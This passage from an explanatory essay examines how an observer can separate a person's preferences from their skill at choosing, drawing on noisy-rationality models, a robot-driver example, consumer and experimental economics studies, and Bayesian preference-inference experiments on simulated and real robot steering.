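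Prize money depends on total strokes, and a golfer who learned of the pattern would probably want to get rid of it. This suggests that the pattern is a mistake, though the record of putts can't rule out that golfers simply hate to finish a hole over par and are willing to lose strokes to avoid it.

These golfers are expert putters. They reliably choose well among an enormous range of possible strokes, so almost any formula would give them a very low τ. Yet they err in the same direction thousands of times. An observer who assumed that experts make no systematic errors would have to conclude that these golfers value a stroke saved for par more than a stroke gained for birdie, although both count the same on the scorecard.

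## Separating what a person wants from how well they choose

The scorecard gives an observer some reason to call the golfers' weaker birdie putts mistakes, but the observer has no comparable evidence about the driver's trips. Even if the observer assumes the noisily rational rule, which excludes the strange planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the same trips fit many combinations of preference and expertise.

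### One record, many drivers

Suppose the driver takes the permitted route on 70 of 100 trips. It is better by *w* − 2 minutes, so under the noisily rational rule:

1. The odds of the permitted route against the shortcut are exp((*w* − 2)/τ).
2. The observed odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, so (*w* − 2)/τ = ln 2.33 = 0.847.
3. Therefore *w* = 2 + 0.847τ.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so for every τ there is a *w* that gives exactly 70%, as the first three columns below show. The last two columns give the same drivers' predicted choices in situations the observer hasn't seen.

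| τ | *w* | Permitted route, 2-minute detour | Permitted route, 3-minute detour | Shorter of two permitted routes, 1 minute apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 70% | 0.01% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 2.85 | 70% | 46% | 73% |
| 5 | 6.24 | 70% | 66% | 55% |

The driver in the top row chooses very carefully but has little preference between the routes, while the driver in the bottom row cares a lot about the restricted area but chooses badly. Observing another ten thousand trips past the same junction would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but it wouldn't help show which row is correct.

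A helper who only picks a route for the usual trip can ignore the difference, because the permitted route is better for all three drivers. But if roadworks make the detour 5 minutes, the driver with *w* = 6.24 would still want to go round, while the other two would want to cross.

The last column suggests a way to break the tie. Suppose the driver also passes a junction with two permitted routes, one of them a minute shorter, and takes the shorter one on 73 of 100 trips. The restricted area plays no part in this choice, so *w* drops out of the formula. The odds are 73 to 27, which gives 1/τ = ln 2.70 = 0.995, and τ is about 1. Putting this into the first equation gives a *w* of about 2.85. (With only 100 trips, chance alone would allow a τ anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8, so these figures are rough.)

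This works only if τ is the same at both junctions. If the turning into the restricted area is harder to judge and the driver's τ there is 3, the same 70 trips imply a *w* of 4.5. The chess results suggest that τ may well differ between junctions, since the difficulty of a position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating did.

The observer could instead stay at the first junction and wait for the detour to change length. The driver takes each route half the time when the length of the detour equals *w*, whatever τ is. This avoids comparing junctions, but it assumes the driver knows how long the detour is.

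If mistakes are random, the observer can tell which action a person prefers without breaking the tie, by looking at the majority of choices, but not how strongly they prefer it. Under the noisily rational rule, a person takes an action more than half the time only if it is the better of the two, which is why *w* is above 2 in every row of the table.

When errors are systematic, a person's most frequent choice can misrepresent what they want. The driver who thought the shortcut saved 6 minutes took it on 70% of trips, although it was the worse route. An observer who collects more of these trips will only become more confident in the wrong answer.

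### Tasks with a known goal

The second junction helped because the observer assumed that a driver would rather save a minute when nothing else is at stake. More generally, the observer can find or set a task with a clear goal, measure how often the person fails to achieve it, and use the resulting τ where the goal is unclear.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) severely criticise economists who try to correct people's choices, but even they allow that it may be reasonable to model some choices as mistakes. In some retail energy markets, for example, suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier when the tariffs are complicated. It seems safe to assume that customers would rather pay less for any given quantity of energy. They stress that the ranking of tariffs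 by price is objective and doesn't depend on what the customer perceives.

The method also assumes that the person has no other goal in the task. Suppose the longer of the two permitted routes has a pleasant view, worth half a minute to the driver. The real difference between those routes is then half a minute, τ falls to 0.5, and the estimate of *w* falls from 2.85 to 2.43. The kitting task had the same weakness.

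Aspirin is a harder case. In 2013 a pack of 100 Bayer tablets cost $6.29 on the website of the American pharmacy chain CVS, while the chain's own brand, with the same active ingredient, dosage and directions, cost $1.99. If shoppers want only the aspirin, everyone who buys Bayer overpays by $4.30. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues made the same calculation in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015) for all the packaged goods in their sample that had a comparable store brand. Americans spent about $196 billion a year on these goods, and would have spent $44 billion less at store-brand prices.

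But this total counts every purchase of a national brand as a waste of money. Some shoppers may trust a familiar name more or find it comforting, and the total does not separate them from shoppers who wrongly believe that Bayer works better.

### What pharmacists buy

Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore looked at what people who know a lot about medicines buy for themselves. They used records from about 125,000 American households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping between 2004 and 2011. They also asked members of these households what their occupations were and had them pick the active ingredients of five headache brands from a list. The average respondent got 59% right, and pharmacists got 89%.

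Pharmacists bought the national brand of headache remedy only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. The 9% may overstate how often pharmacists choose it, because other people in the household also shop and store brands sometimes sell out. Among the 22 pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%, though they made only 109 purchases in total.

Pharmacists differ from other people in more than their knowledge of medicines, so the researchers compared shoppers in the same chain, market and quarter, and controlled for income and other characteristics. With these controls, households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician were 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. Nurses bought more store brands than lawyers, who have more schooling and higher incomes. Free samples at work don't seem to explain the pattern, because occupation still had a sizeable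 effect among people who weren't currently employed.

Shoppers who could name all the ingredients were also 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. This is weaker evidence than the pharmacists' purchases, because thrifty people may both read labels and buy cheaply, whereas few people become pharmacists because they are thrifty.

The step from these figures to mistakes goes as follows:

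1. A household buys the national brand when the extra value it sees in the brand is at least as great as the extra price.
2. The value it sees may differ from the value it would really get.
3. Pharmacists see the real value.
4. Other households would get the same real value as pharmacists.
5. So when other households buy the brand more often in the same shops, they are overestimating it.

This method adds the assumption in step 4. Bronnenberg and colleagues support it by showing that well-informed shoppers have much the same preferences as others over measurable features, such as whether a pill is a tablet or a caplet. They also argue that any remaining difference should work against their result, since physicians probably care more than most people about good medicine. Knowing the ingredients of headache remedies also didn't predict buying store-brand salt or sugar, which is hard to explain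 if these shoppers were just thrifty in general.

The assumption fails if, for example, Bayer relieves a headache better because the person taking it expects it to. Then the pharmacist and the trusting customer get different value from the same pill, neither is making a mistake, and telling the customer about the ingredients would leave them worse off. The researchers acknowledge this and note that drugs are known to have placebo effects that depend on the brand.

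The method doesn't always find mistakes. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef was associated with buying more store brands in 148 and fewer in 93, and on average it reduced purchases of national brands by only 2%. Experts evidently think many branded foods are worth the money, so the method gives no reason to think other people are wrong to buy them.

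The comparison also shows the direction of an error but not its cost. To work out how much a household loses, the researchers would need to know the price difference at which informed shoppers change brands, which they could estimate only by adding assumptions about demand and pricing.

For the robot driver, an observer could look for that switching point directly. Suppose experienced drivers take the permitted route on 95 of 100 trips and start to prefer the shortcut once the detour is longer than 5 minutes. Their *w* is then 5 and their τ is about 1. If the new driver who takes the permitted route on 70 trips has the same preferences, that driver's *w* is also 5 and τ is about 3.5. Assuming the same preferences is riskier here than it was for aspirin. Headaches are much the same for pharmacists and everyone else, but years in the job may have changed how drivers feel about restricted areas,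 and those who hated the detours may have left.

### People who revise their own choices

Another way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to show it to the person who made it. The statistician Leonard Savage once gave inconsistent answers to a question about gambles, thought again, changed one of them, and said he had corrected an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment based on this idea with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

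The participants first saw some general rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was that somebody who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, they could let it make a relevant choice for them or make that choice themselves, and money depended on the decision. Six rules were standard principles of decision theory. Another six were their opposites, such as choosing C over A in the same case, which the researchers included to test whether people would accept any rule they were shown.

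The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had taken these choices from earlier studies because people tended to break the rules when making them. Finally, whenever a participant had accepted a rule and then broken it, the screen showed the rule next to the conflicting choices. The participant could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or change nothing. Participants' payment could depend on their revised decisions as well as their original ones.

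About 85% of participants accepted each standard rule, and about 10% accepted its opposite. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

| What people did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
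| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken lottery choices and the 13% as mistakes in accepting the rule. They don't need to know anyone's preferences, because each person decides whether the choice or accepting the rule was the mistake. But they do assume that later choices better reflect what people want, since by then people have seen what the rule implies.

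The opposite rules help support this assumption. If people had revised their choices only to look consistent or to please the researchers, they should have done so just as often to follow the opposite rules. They did so less than half as often, though 20% is still a substantial rate for rules that make no sense.

The 37% of conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret, because some people may have been too tired to revise choices they didn't mean. In another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice instead of accepting a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

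An online version with 500 people gave weaker results. It tested one rule, which says that somebody who prefers A to B should also prefer a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. People changed their lotteries to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31%. Participants who scored above average on a test of careful thinking changed their lotteries 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time, compared with 36% and 17% for below-average scorers. When a rule is this abstract, people may revise their choices to fit it without agreeing with it, because they trust it more than their own judgement.

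An observer could show the driver a log of the 30 shortcuts and ask which ones the driver would take back. If the driver names nearly all of them, a high *w* and poor control become more likely than weak concern. The driver should answer in private, because a driver who was happy to cross the area might also disown every trip in front of a supervisor.

### Watching someone learn

Suppose practice lowers a beginner's τ but doesn't change their preferences or beliefs. The share of trips on the permitted route will then move further from 50% over time, but it can't cross 50%, because (*w* − 2)/τ keeps its sign. A driver who takes the permitted route on 40% of trips in the first month and 90% in the sixth must therefore have changed in some other way, perhaps by learning how long the detour really is or by coming to care more about the area.

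In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can prove about the preferences of someone who is still learning. One example is a film recommendation service whose user doesn't yet know which films they like. The observer sees the person's actions but not their rewards. What the observer can prove depends heavily on how the person learns. The paper contains proofs but no data on people.

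A person's regret is the total reward they have missed by not taking the best action every time. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Many learning methods have this property, so it is a fairly weak assumption to make about a person. An observer who makes it can easily find the best action by supposing that the person wants whatever they did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this will miss at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

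However, the observer can't learn how much better the best action is than the others. The proof uses a person who takes the same action every time. This person has no regret whether that action is worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the actions are worth the same. No method of inference can tell these cases apart, however long the record is. Likewise, if a driver soon settles on the permitted route and never leaves it, the observer learns that *w* is at least 2, but not whether it is 2.1 or 30.

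The other type is a noisily rational learner, who applies the noisily rational rule to their current estimates of the rewards. These estimates may be wrong at first but approach the truth. The observer can then estimate differences in value from how often the person takes each action. With two actions, the estimated difference is τ × ln(share of one / share of the other), which gave 0.847τ for the driver.

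Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this estimate improves as the record grows. If the learner's total error over *T* choices grows no faster than the square root of *T*, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average per choice goes to zero. The guarantee starts once the learner has tried every action, and it is weak if they hardly ever take some of them.

The driver's early mistakes bias the estimate of *w*, but the bias shrinks as the observer sees more trips. Suppose the driver has *w* = 2.85 and τ = 1, and wrongly believes for the first 20 trips that the shortcut saves 4 minutes. The driver takes the permitted route on only 24% of those trips. An observer who assumes the driver knew the facts all along will estimate *w* at about 2.44 from the first 100 trips, and at about 2.81 from the first 1,000.

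Mistakes help an observer measure how strong a preference is, because how often a noisy chooser fails to take the better action shows how much better it is. A perfect chooser's actions show only which one is better. But the method assumes that the observer already knows τ (the paper uses β = 1/τ). If τ is unknown, observing the noisily rational learner again establishes only that *w* = 2 + 0.847τ, though very accurately. The method also assumes that the learner ends up with the truth, which people don't always do. For example, the driver who wrongly thinks the detour is longer on market days will never find out if they always take the shortcut on those days.

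### Whether there is a true preference to find

Using any of the four kinds of evidence means assuming that the person has a preference that mistakes partly hide. Infante and colleagues call recovering this preference "preference purification", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist decides which choices were mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning, and uses the result to measure what is good for that person. They object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe in detail how the shell distorts choices, but they don't explain how the inner agent thinks or why anyone should believe it exists.

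A person's wants are difficult to separate from how well they choose when their choice depends on something that doesn't seem to matter. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students first received the mug and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. It's hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but the results don't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

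Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what somebody should eat next week, but removing the effect of hunger doesn't settle whether a person really prefers an apple or a Mars bar. They may have no preference beyond what they feel at one time or another.

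The same thing could happen to the driver. Suppose the driver accepts a detour of up to 7 minutes when the map shows the restricted area in red, and up to 3 minutes when it shows the area in grey. The driver may be perfectly reliable under each map and have no *w* that holds for both, but an observer who assumes one true *w* might take the average, 5, and call the driver noisy.

This objection applies to any model that describes a person as a reward function plus a planner. The reward function corresponds to the inner agent and the planner to the shell. If the split is used only to predict trips, nobody has to believe in the inner agent. The problem arises when a helper overrules the driver's choice because the reward function implies that the driver wanted something else.

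Hausman, one of the philosophers Infante and colleagues criticised, wrote a reply. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they accept that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they describe. A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how somebody reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference could then be one that fits with the person's other beliefs and desires, with no need for a hidden reasoner who holds it. But this wouldn't settle the price of the mug if $3.12 and $7.12 fit equally well with everything else about the person.

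### Doing without true preferences

Some behavioural economists have stopped looking for one true preference and defer to choices directly. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say roughly that one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They show that this is the most discerning standard that never overrules a choice. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the standard is attractive because it requires no potentially unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind people's choices.

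The standard works well for the driver with two maps. That driver always goes round when the detour is under 3 minutes and always crosses when it is over 7, so a helper can do the same. Between 3 and 7 minutes, the standard doesn't settle which route is better. Bernheim gives a similar example in a later paper, in which a person will accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked. He concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

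When choice is noisy in the ordinary way, though, the standard ranks very few options. Over enough trips, a noisily rational driver will take both routes, so neither counts as unambiguously better. Even a single slip of the thumb in a thousand trips would have the same effect. For a beginner, the standard ranks almost no options unless the observer first discards some choices as mistakes.

Bernheim's later account allows this separation for one kind of mistake. He rejects the usual definitions as circular, because economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and identify true preferences from the choices that aren't mistaken. He asks instead whether the person understood what the options would lead to. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside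 before, but she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas and takes it. Only her judgement about the boxes is faulty, and an observer can establish this by showing her what is in them, without a theory of her inner self.

Bernheim doubts that people have complete preferences already formed in their minds. He thinks they weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and may weigh them differently on different occasions. So he and Infante and colleagues can agree that the mug has no single true value. They can also agree that someone who picks the wrong energy tariff because it is confusing has made a mistake.

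The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are more optimistic about recovering preferences. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they argue that choices can also reveal mistakes, if the researcher makes explicit assumptions about what sort of mistakes people make. Bets are good evidence because they show what somebody believes. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and a man will pay more for a bet that wins $10 if the next toss is tails than for one that wins $10 if it is heads. If he cares about the result only for the money, he has a false belief about the coin, however much he values money.

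An observer can use this method on the driver who thinks the shortcut saves 6 minutes. The observer couldn't distinguish that belief from weak concern using the record of trips, but could do so using a bet on travel times. If the driver bets that the shortcut saves 6 minutes, the observer can replace 2 with 6 in the formula, and the 70% of trips through the restricted area then imply that *w* = 5.15. But the method needs a detailed model of how people choose, and Bernheim objects to such approaches because economists often know too little about that process to justify a model of it.

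### When to override a choice

Calling something a mistake makes it easier to justify interfering with it. Infante and colleagues compare a policy that helps people avoid mistakes with a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may be right, but the child does want the chocolate and isn't making a mistake. When economists describe adults' inconsistent choices as errors, they seem to be helping people rather than overruling them, even if they have only replaced those people's judgement with their own.

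Bernheim's test separates a misunderstanding that the person could recognise from a preference that the observer dislikes. Once a driver who was mistaken about the travel time learns the correct one, the helper can respect whatever the driver does, including taking the shortcut, which a driver with *w* = 1 would still want.

A slip of the thumb fits the test less neatly, since the driver understands both routes. But a helper can recognise a slip without knowing the driver's preferences in general. The helper only needs to know that the driver said they were taking the permitted route, swerved, and immediately tried to steer back. Infante and colleagues' objection has little force against such a modest claim.

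Cases are difficult when the observer suspects a mistake but has only the pattern of trips as evidence. Suppose the helper thinks that the driver has *w* = 2.85 and τ = 1, so that the 30 shortcuts in 100 trips are errors that each lost the driver 0.85 minutes. If so, overriding all of them gains the driver about 26 minutes. But perhaps the driver took the shortcut only when carrying frozen food, and it was better by 3 minutes on each of those trips. Overriding them would leave the driver 90 minutes worse off. If these are the only two possibilities, the helper should override only when at least 78% sure that the shortcuts were errors, and should be surer still if the driver minds losing control of the robot.

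The robot could more easily stop at the turning and ask the driver to confirm. This takes a few seconds and catches most slips. It also lets the driver revise the choice, so the observer will learn from the answers which shortcuts the driver meant to take.

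## Estimating preferences and expertise together

In the earlier examples, the observer found one unknown first and used it to work out the other. The second junction gave τ, for instance, which then gave *w*. Often the evidence doesn't allow this. An observer may have forty trips through different streets, several kinds of zone that the driver might care about, and no single junction that reveals τ. The observer can then check how well each combination of preferences and expertise explains everything the driver did.

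### Updating the odds of each pair

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. The simplest version of their procedure goes like this:

1. List the pairs of preference and temperature that the person might have, and give each pair a starting probability.
2. For each pair, work out the probability of every action the person took.
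3. Multiply these probabilities together. The result is the probability of the whole record under that pair.
4. Multiply it by the pair's starting probability.
5. Divide each pair's result by the total for all pairs, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.
6. To find the probability of a particular preference, add up all the pairs that contain it. Do the same for temperatures.

When more trips come in, the new probabilities become the starting ones.

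Suppose the observer knows that *w* is either 1 or 3 and that τ is either 0.5 or 2, and gives each of the four pairs a starting probability of 25%. The driver takes the permitted route on 7 of 10 trips. The column after the starting probabilities shows what the observer should believe after those trips, and the last column does the same after ten more trips, described below.

| *w* | τ | Permitted route on one trip | Probability of the record | After 10 trips | After 10 more |
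|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.0000002 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 | 38% | 0.00026 | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.00070 | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 62% | 0.0019 | 67% | 86% |

The two rows with *w* = 3 add up to 91%, and the two rows with τ = 2 add up to 76%. So the observer can be fairly confident that the driver prefers to avoid the restricted area, and somewhat confident that the driver often errs.

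An analyst who assumed from the start that τ = 0.5 would be 99.97% sure that *w* = 3. At that temperature, a driver with *w* = 3 takes the permitted route 7.4 times as often as a driver with *w* = 1, so each permitted trip multiplies the odds in favour of *w* = 3 by 7.4 and each shortcut divides them by 7.4. Seven permitted trips and three shortcuts therefore multiply the odds by 7.4 four times, to nearly 3,000 to 1. At τ = 2, each trip changes the odds by a factor of only 1.65, and the same ten trips give odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. An analyst who overestimates a driver's expertise will therefore treat each trip as much stronger evidence than it is.

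Now the driver passes the junction with two permitted routes, 1 minute apart, and takes the shorter one on 6 of 10 trips. This result is much more likely for a driver with τ = 2 than for one with τ = 0.5, who would usually take the shorter route 8 or 9 times. The probability of τ = 2 therefore rises from 76% to 98%. The probability of *w* = 3 falls from 91% to 88%, although the restricted area played no part in these trips. The observer is now more confident that the driver is unreliable, so the first ten trips are weaker evidence that *w* = 3.

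The starting probabilities matter too. If the observer had begun 90% sure that the driver was careful (τ = 0.5), the first ten trips would have left only a 26% probability of τ = 2, and the next ten would have raised it to 82%. More trips would eventually outweigh the starting belief with these four pairs.

The observer's list may also omit the true pair. A driver with *w* = 12 and τ = 11.8 takes the permitted route on 70% of trips, as several drivers in the previous section do. After 100 trips at this rate, the observer with four pairs would be more than 99.9% sure that *w* = 3 and τ = 2, because no other pair on the list predicts a rate close to 70%. Bayes' rule only compares the listed pairs with each other, so the most probable one can still be far from the true values.

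### Simulated drivers and five kinds of preference

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated people who steered a robot across a grid to a target, one square at a time. They generated five environments semi-randomly, each with its own arrangement of zones and obstacles. Five features of the trip could matter to the simulated person:

- the length of the path
- whether the robot was on a preferred road, and going the right way along it
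- whether it was in an area to avoid
- whether it was in a slow-down area
- whether it was in an area with heavy traffic

A person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, so five weights represent their preferences. Because only the ratio of value to τ affects behaviour, the researchers made each candidate's weights add up to 1.

Even with only five possible values for each weight, there are 3,124 combinations, and combining each with six temperatures from 0.01 to 10 gives more than 15,000 pairs. The researchers instead drew 5, 10, 15 or 20 sets of weights at random and combined each with all six temperatures, which left between 30 and 120 pairs. They calculated the probability of each move from the soft action values described earlier.

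They ran 300 simulated cases, covering every combination of five environments, five runs, four list sizes and three levels of expertise. In each case they picked one pair from the list as the truth and generated 20 episodes, each a trip to the same target from a random starting point. They then estimated the person's preferences and expertise under three conditions.

| Condition | What the observer assumes | What the observer estimates |
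|---|---|---|
| Joint estimation | Only that the truth is on the list | Weights and τ |
| Fixed preferences | One set of weights, which is wrong | τ |
| Fixed expertise | One τ, which is wrong and from a different level of expertise | Weights |

Observers who assumed the wrong preferences often misjudged expertise, especially when it was medium or high. Joint estimation came closer to the true τ. These results confirm the concern about the kitting task, that judging everybody by one standard could make unusual preferences look like low expertise.

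The opposite error did more damage. When the observer assumed the wrong expertise, the regret of the estimated preferences was about 100 times larger than with joint estimation. Regret here is the difference between a situation's value under the true preferences and under the estimated ones, averaged over all situations and divided by the largest true value. This differs from its earlier meaning of missed reward. A regret near 0 means that situations have almost the same value under both sets of preferences.

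The factor of 100 comes from a comparison with an observer for whom the researchers always chose a τ from the wrong level of expertise, such as a low or medium level for an expert. An observer whose guess was only slightly off would presumably do much better. Still, researchers who learn preferences from demonstrations commonly assume that the demonstrator is an expert, which is the same kind of error when the demonstrator is a beginner.

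Joint estimation probably worked because the trips started in different places. Some choices along the way involved no zones, and these show how reliably the person takes a short path, much as the second junction did for the driver. Every simulated person also followed the model exactly, with a fixed τ, fixed weights and a correct map. The 300 cases are good evidence that the calculation can recover the true values when its assumptions hold, but they can't show that the assumptions hold for people.

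Joint estimation found the right level of expertise in most cases after 5 episodes, but it needed about 15 to estimate the preferences well. Regret was already close to 0 after about 10 episodes, because different preference weights often lead to the same behaviour.

After 20 episodes the observer could tell that someone was a beginner, but couldn't distinguish between very low levels of expertise, such as τ = 5 and τ = 10. When two options are 1 minute apart, a person with τ = 5 takes the better one 55% of the time and a person with τ = 10 takes it 52% of the time, so it takes many choices to notice the difference. In another 100 cases with up to 40 episodes, the joint estimates for beginners improved, while the estimates that assumed wrong preferences did not.

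The same thing should happen among experts, since people with τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.09 both choose almost perfectly. But the researchers measured error as the difference between the true and estimated τ, so confusing these two experts is an error of only 0.08, while confusing the two beginners is an error of 5.

Beginners' preferences were also harder to recover. Their estimated weights were less similar to the true ones, even though regret stayed near 0. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues take the low regret as a sign that the estimates were good enough to reproduce the behaviour. But with a large τ, the soft value of a situation depends a lot on the number of options, whatever the person wants, so low regret is weaker evidence of good estimates for a beginner than for an expert.

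### When the list leaves out the truth

The researchers also simulated people whose weights were missing from the list and whose τ could be anywhere between 0.01 and 10. With 20 sets of weights on the list, regret was about 6 times larger than for people whose true values were included, and the average error in τ tripled. The estimates were worse when the true values were further from the listed ones.

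In a further test with lists of 20 to 100 sets of weights, regret fell as the list grew if the person's true weights were missing from it. Regret rose if they were on it, since each extra candidate is another chance to find a wrong pair that fits. Both effects were small, with correlations of about 0.1.

Another way round the problem is to search instead of listing. The researchers adapted a sampling method that wanders through a fine grid of possible weights and temperatures:

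1. Start at a random pair.
2. Pick a neighbouring pair at random and calculate how probable the record is under it, allowing for the starting probabilities.
3. If the neighbour is more probable than the current pair, move there. If it is less probable, move there only some of the time, with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times and average the pairs visited.

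In the driver example after the first ten trips, the pair *w* = 3 and τ = 2 has a probability of 67%, and the pair *w* = 1 and τ = 2 has 9%. When the search tries a move from the first pair to the second, it accepts the move about one time in seven. In the long run, the search spends time at each pair in proportion to its probability. Each step compares only two pairs, so the search never has to sum over all of them.

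The researchers compared the methods on 100 simulated people whose preferences were not on the list. With 40 episodes per person, the list method's error in τ was about 1.5 times the sampling method's, and its regret was about 2.5 times as large. The two methods estimated the weights about equally well, with an average similarity to the true weights of 0.88 for the list method and 0.90 for the sampling method, where 1 means identical proportions.

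Sampling needed about 20 episodes to match or beat the list on every measure. It also took about 4 times as long to run, because the computer has to solve the whole task again for most of the new pairs it considers. So sampling suits an observer who has a long record but no good idea of what the person might want. An observer who has seen only a few episodes does better with a short list, provided there are good reasons for what is on it.

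### Six people in a simulated warehouse

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used records from an earlier experiment for a test on real behaviour. Eight people had each received a floor plan of a simulated warehouse, marked roads and restricted areas on it, and then steered a robot through the warehouse to a target. One record was missing and another had gaps, which left six usable records.

Each person had made only one trip, so the researchers used the listed method and updated the probabilities after every action. They reduced the preferences to three weights: one for a short path (with a penalty for turns), one for avoiding restricted areas and one for following roads. Combining 19 sets of weights with five temperatures gave 95 pairs. The table gives each person's average over these pairs, along with some counts from the trip.

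| User | Estimated τ | Weight on short path | Weight on avoiding restricted areas | Weight on roads | Steps | Wrong-way moves on roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 148 | 3 |
| 02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 130 | 15 |
| 06 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 162 | 23 |
| 07 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 132 | 15 |
| 05 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 168 | 36 |
| 08 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 176 | 40 |

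The researchers divide the six into a more expert group (01, 02 and 06) and a less expert group (05, 07 and 08). The paper prints the second group's estimates as "< 0.7", but they run from 0.87 to 1.0, so this should be "> 0.7".

Users 05 and 08 fit the idea of low expertise well. Their estimated preferences put two thirds of the weight on a short path, yet they took the longest paths and made the most wrong-way moves. User 05 was also the only user who broke the rule about restricted areas.

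User 07's trip had almost the same number of steps as user 02's and the same number of wrong-way moves, but the estimated τ is nearly three times as high. Among the individual pairs of preferences and expertise, the probability was concentrated around two explanations. Either user 07 was highly expert and didn't care about roads, or user 07 had low expertise and didn't care about avoiding restricted areas.

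The averages in the table combine two different explanations of user 07's behaviour. They would result from a probability of about 19% that user 07 has τ = 0.3 and puts a third of the weight on avoiding restricted areas and none on roads, and about 81% that user 07 has τ = 1 and puts a third of the weight on roads and none on avoiding restricted areas. The averages, τ = 0.87 and a weight of 0.06 on restricted areas, match neither explanation. A helper who relied on them might steer user 07 through a restricted area to save time, which under the first explanation would go against one of the two things user 07 cared about.

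The two explanations make different predictions when the quickest way to the target crosses a restricted area and no road is nearby, because an expert would go round and a beginner would usually cross. The observer could learn more from one such trip than from a dozen trips along roads that avoid the restricted areas. The researchers hope to have the robot ask for the person's response in well-chosen situations in a later version.

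Nobody knows what any of the six wanted or how expert they were, so the researchers checked the estimates indirectly. They worked out how a nearly perfect driver with each person's estimated preferences would have steered. These paths were shorter than the real ones, with 110 to 132 steps instead of 130 to 176, and had far fewer turns. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues conclude that the method can infer what people wanted even when they demonstrated it badly. But every user's estimated weight on a short path was at least 0.4, so a nearly perfect driver was bound to take a shorter path than the user did. The comparison would have given much the same result even if the other weights had been wrong.

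Some of the details are worrying. User 01 spent 86 of 148 steps on the preferred roads, but the path calculated from user 01's estimated preferences doesn't use them at all. The path calculated for user 06 has 37 wrong-way moves, more than the 23 that user 06 made. The researchers attribute this to the estimate that user 06 gave no importance to following roads. But user 06 had marked those roads, and may have wanted to follow them but steered badly, in which case the estimate wrongly treats poor steering as indifference to roads. User 08 never entered a restricted area but has a weight of 0 on avoiding them, which may only mean that the trip gave user 08 no reason to enter one. With six people, one trip each and no independent account of what they wanted, the study illustrates how the method behaves but can't validate it.

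### Students who are able and students who are keen

LaMar (2014) had already tried to separate motivation from expertise in her dissertation, *Models for Understanding Student Thinking using Data from Complex Computerized Science Tasks*, which contains the measurement model for students that she later published. In this model, each student has their own temperature (her β is 1/τ), but all students share the same rewards. The method first estimates how expertise varies across all the students, then uses that distribution as the starting estimate for each one. It therefore needs data from many students, whereas the method in the robot study can estimate one person at a time.

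She tested it on simulated players of peg solitaire, a puzzle in which the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The aim is to leave a single peg. A player may stop and take the score for the current board, or reset the board. In her example, finishing with one peg is worth 5 points, and the player loses 1 point for each extra peg, 0.1 for each move and 1 for each reset.

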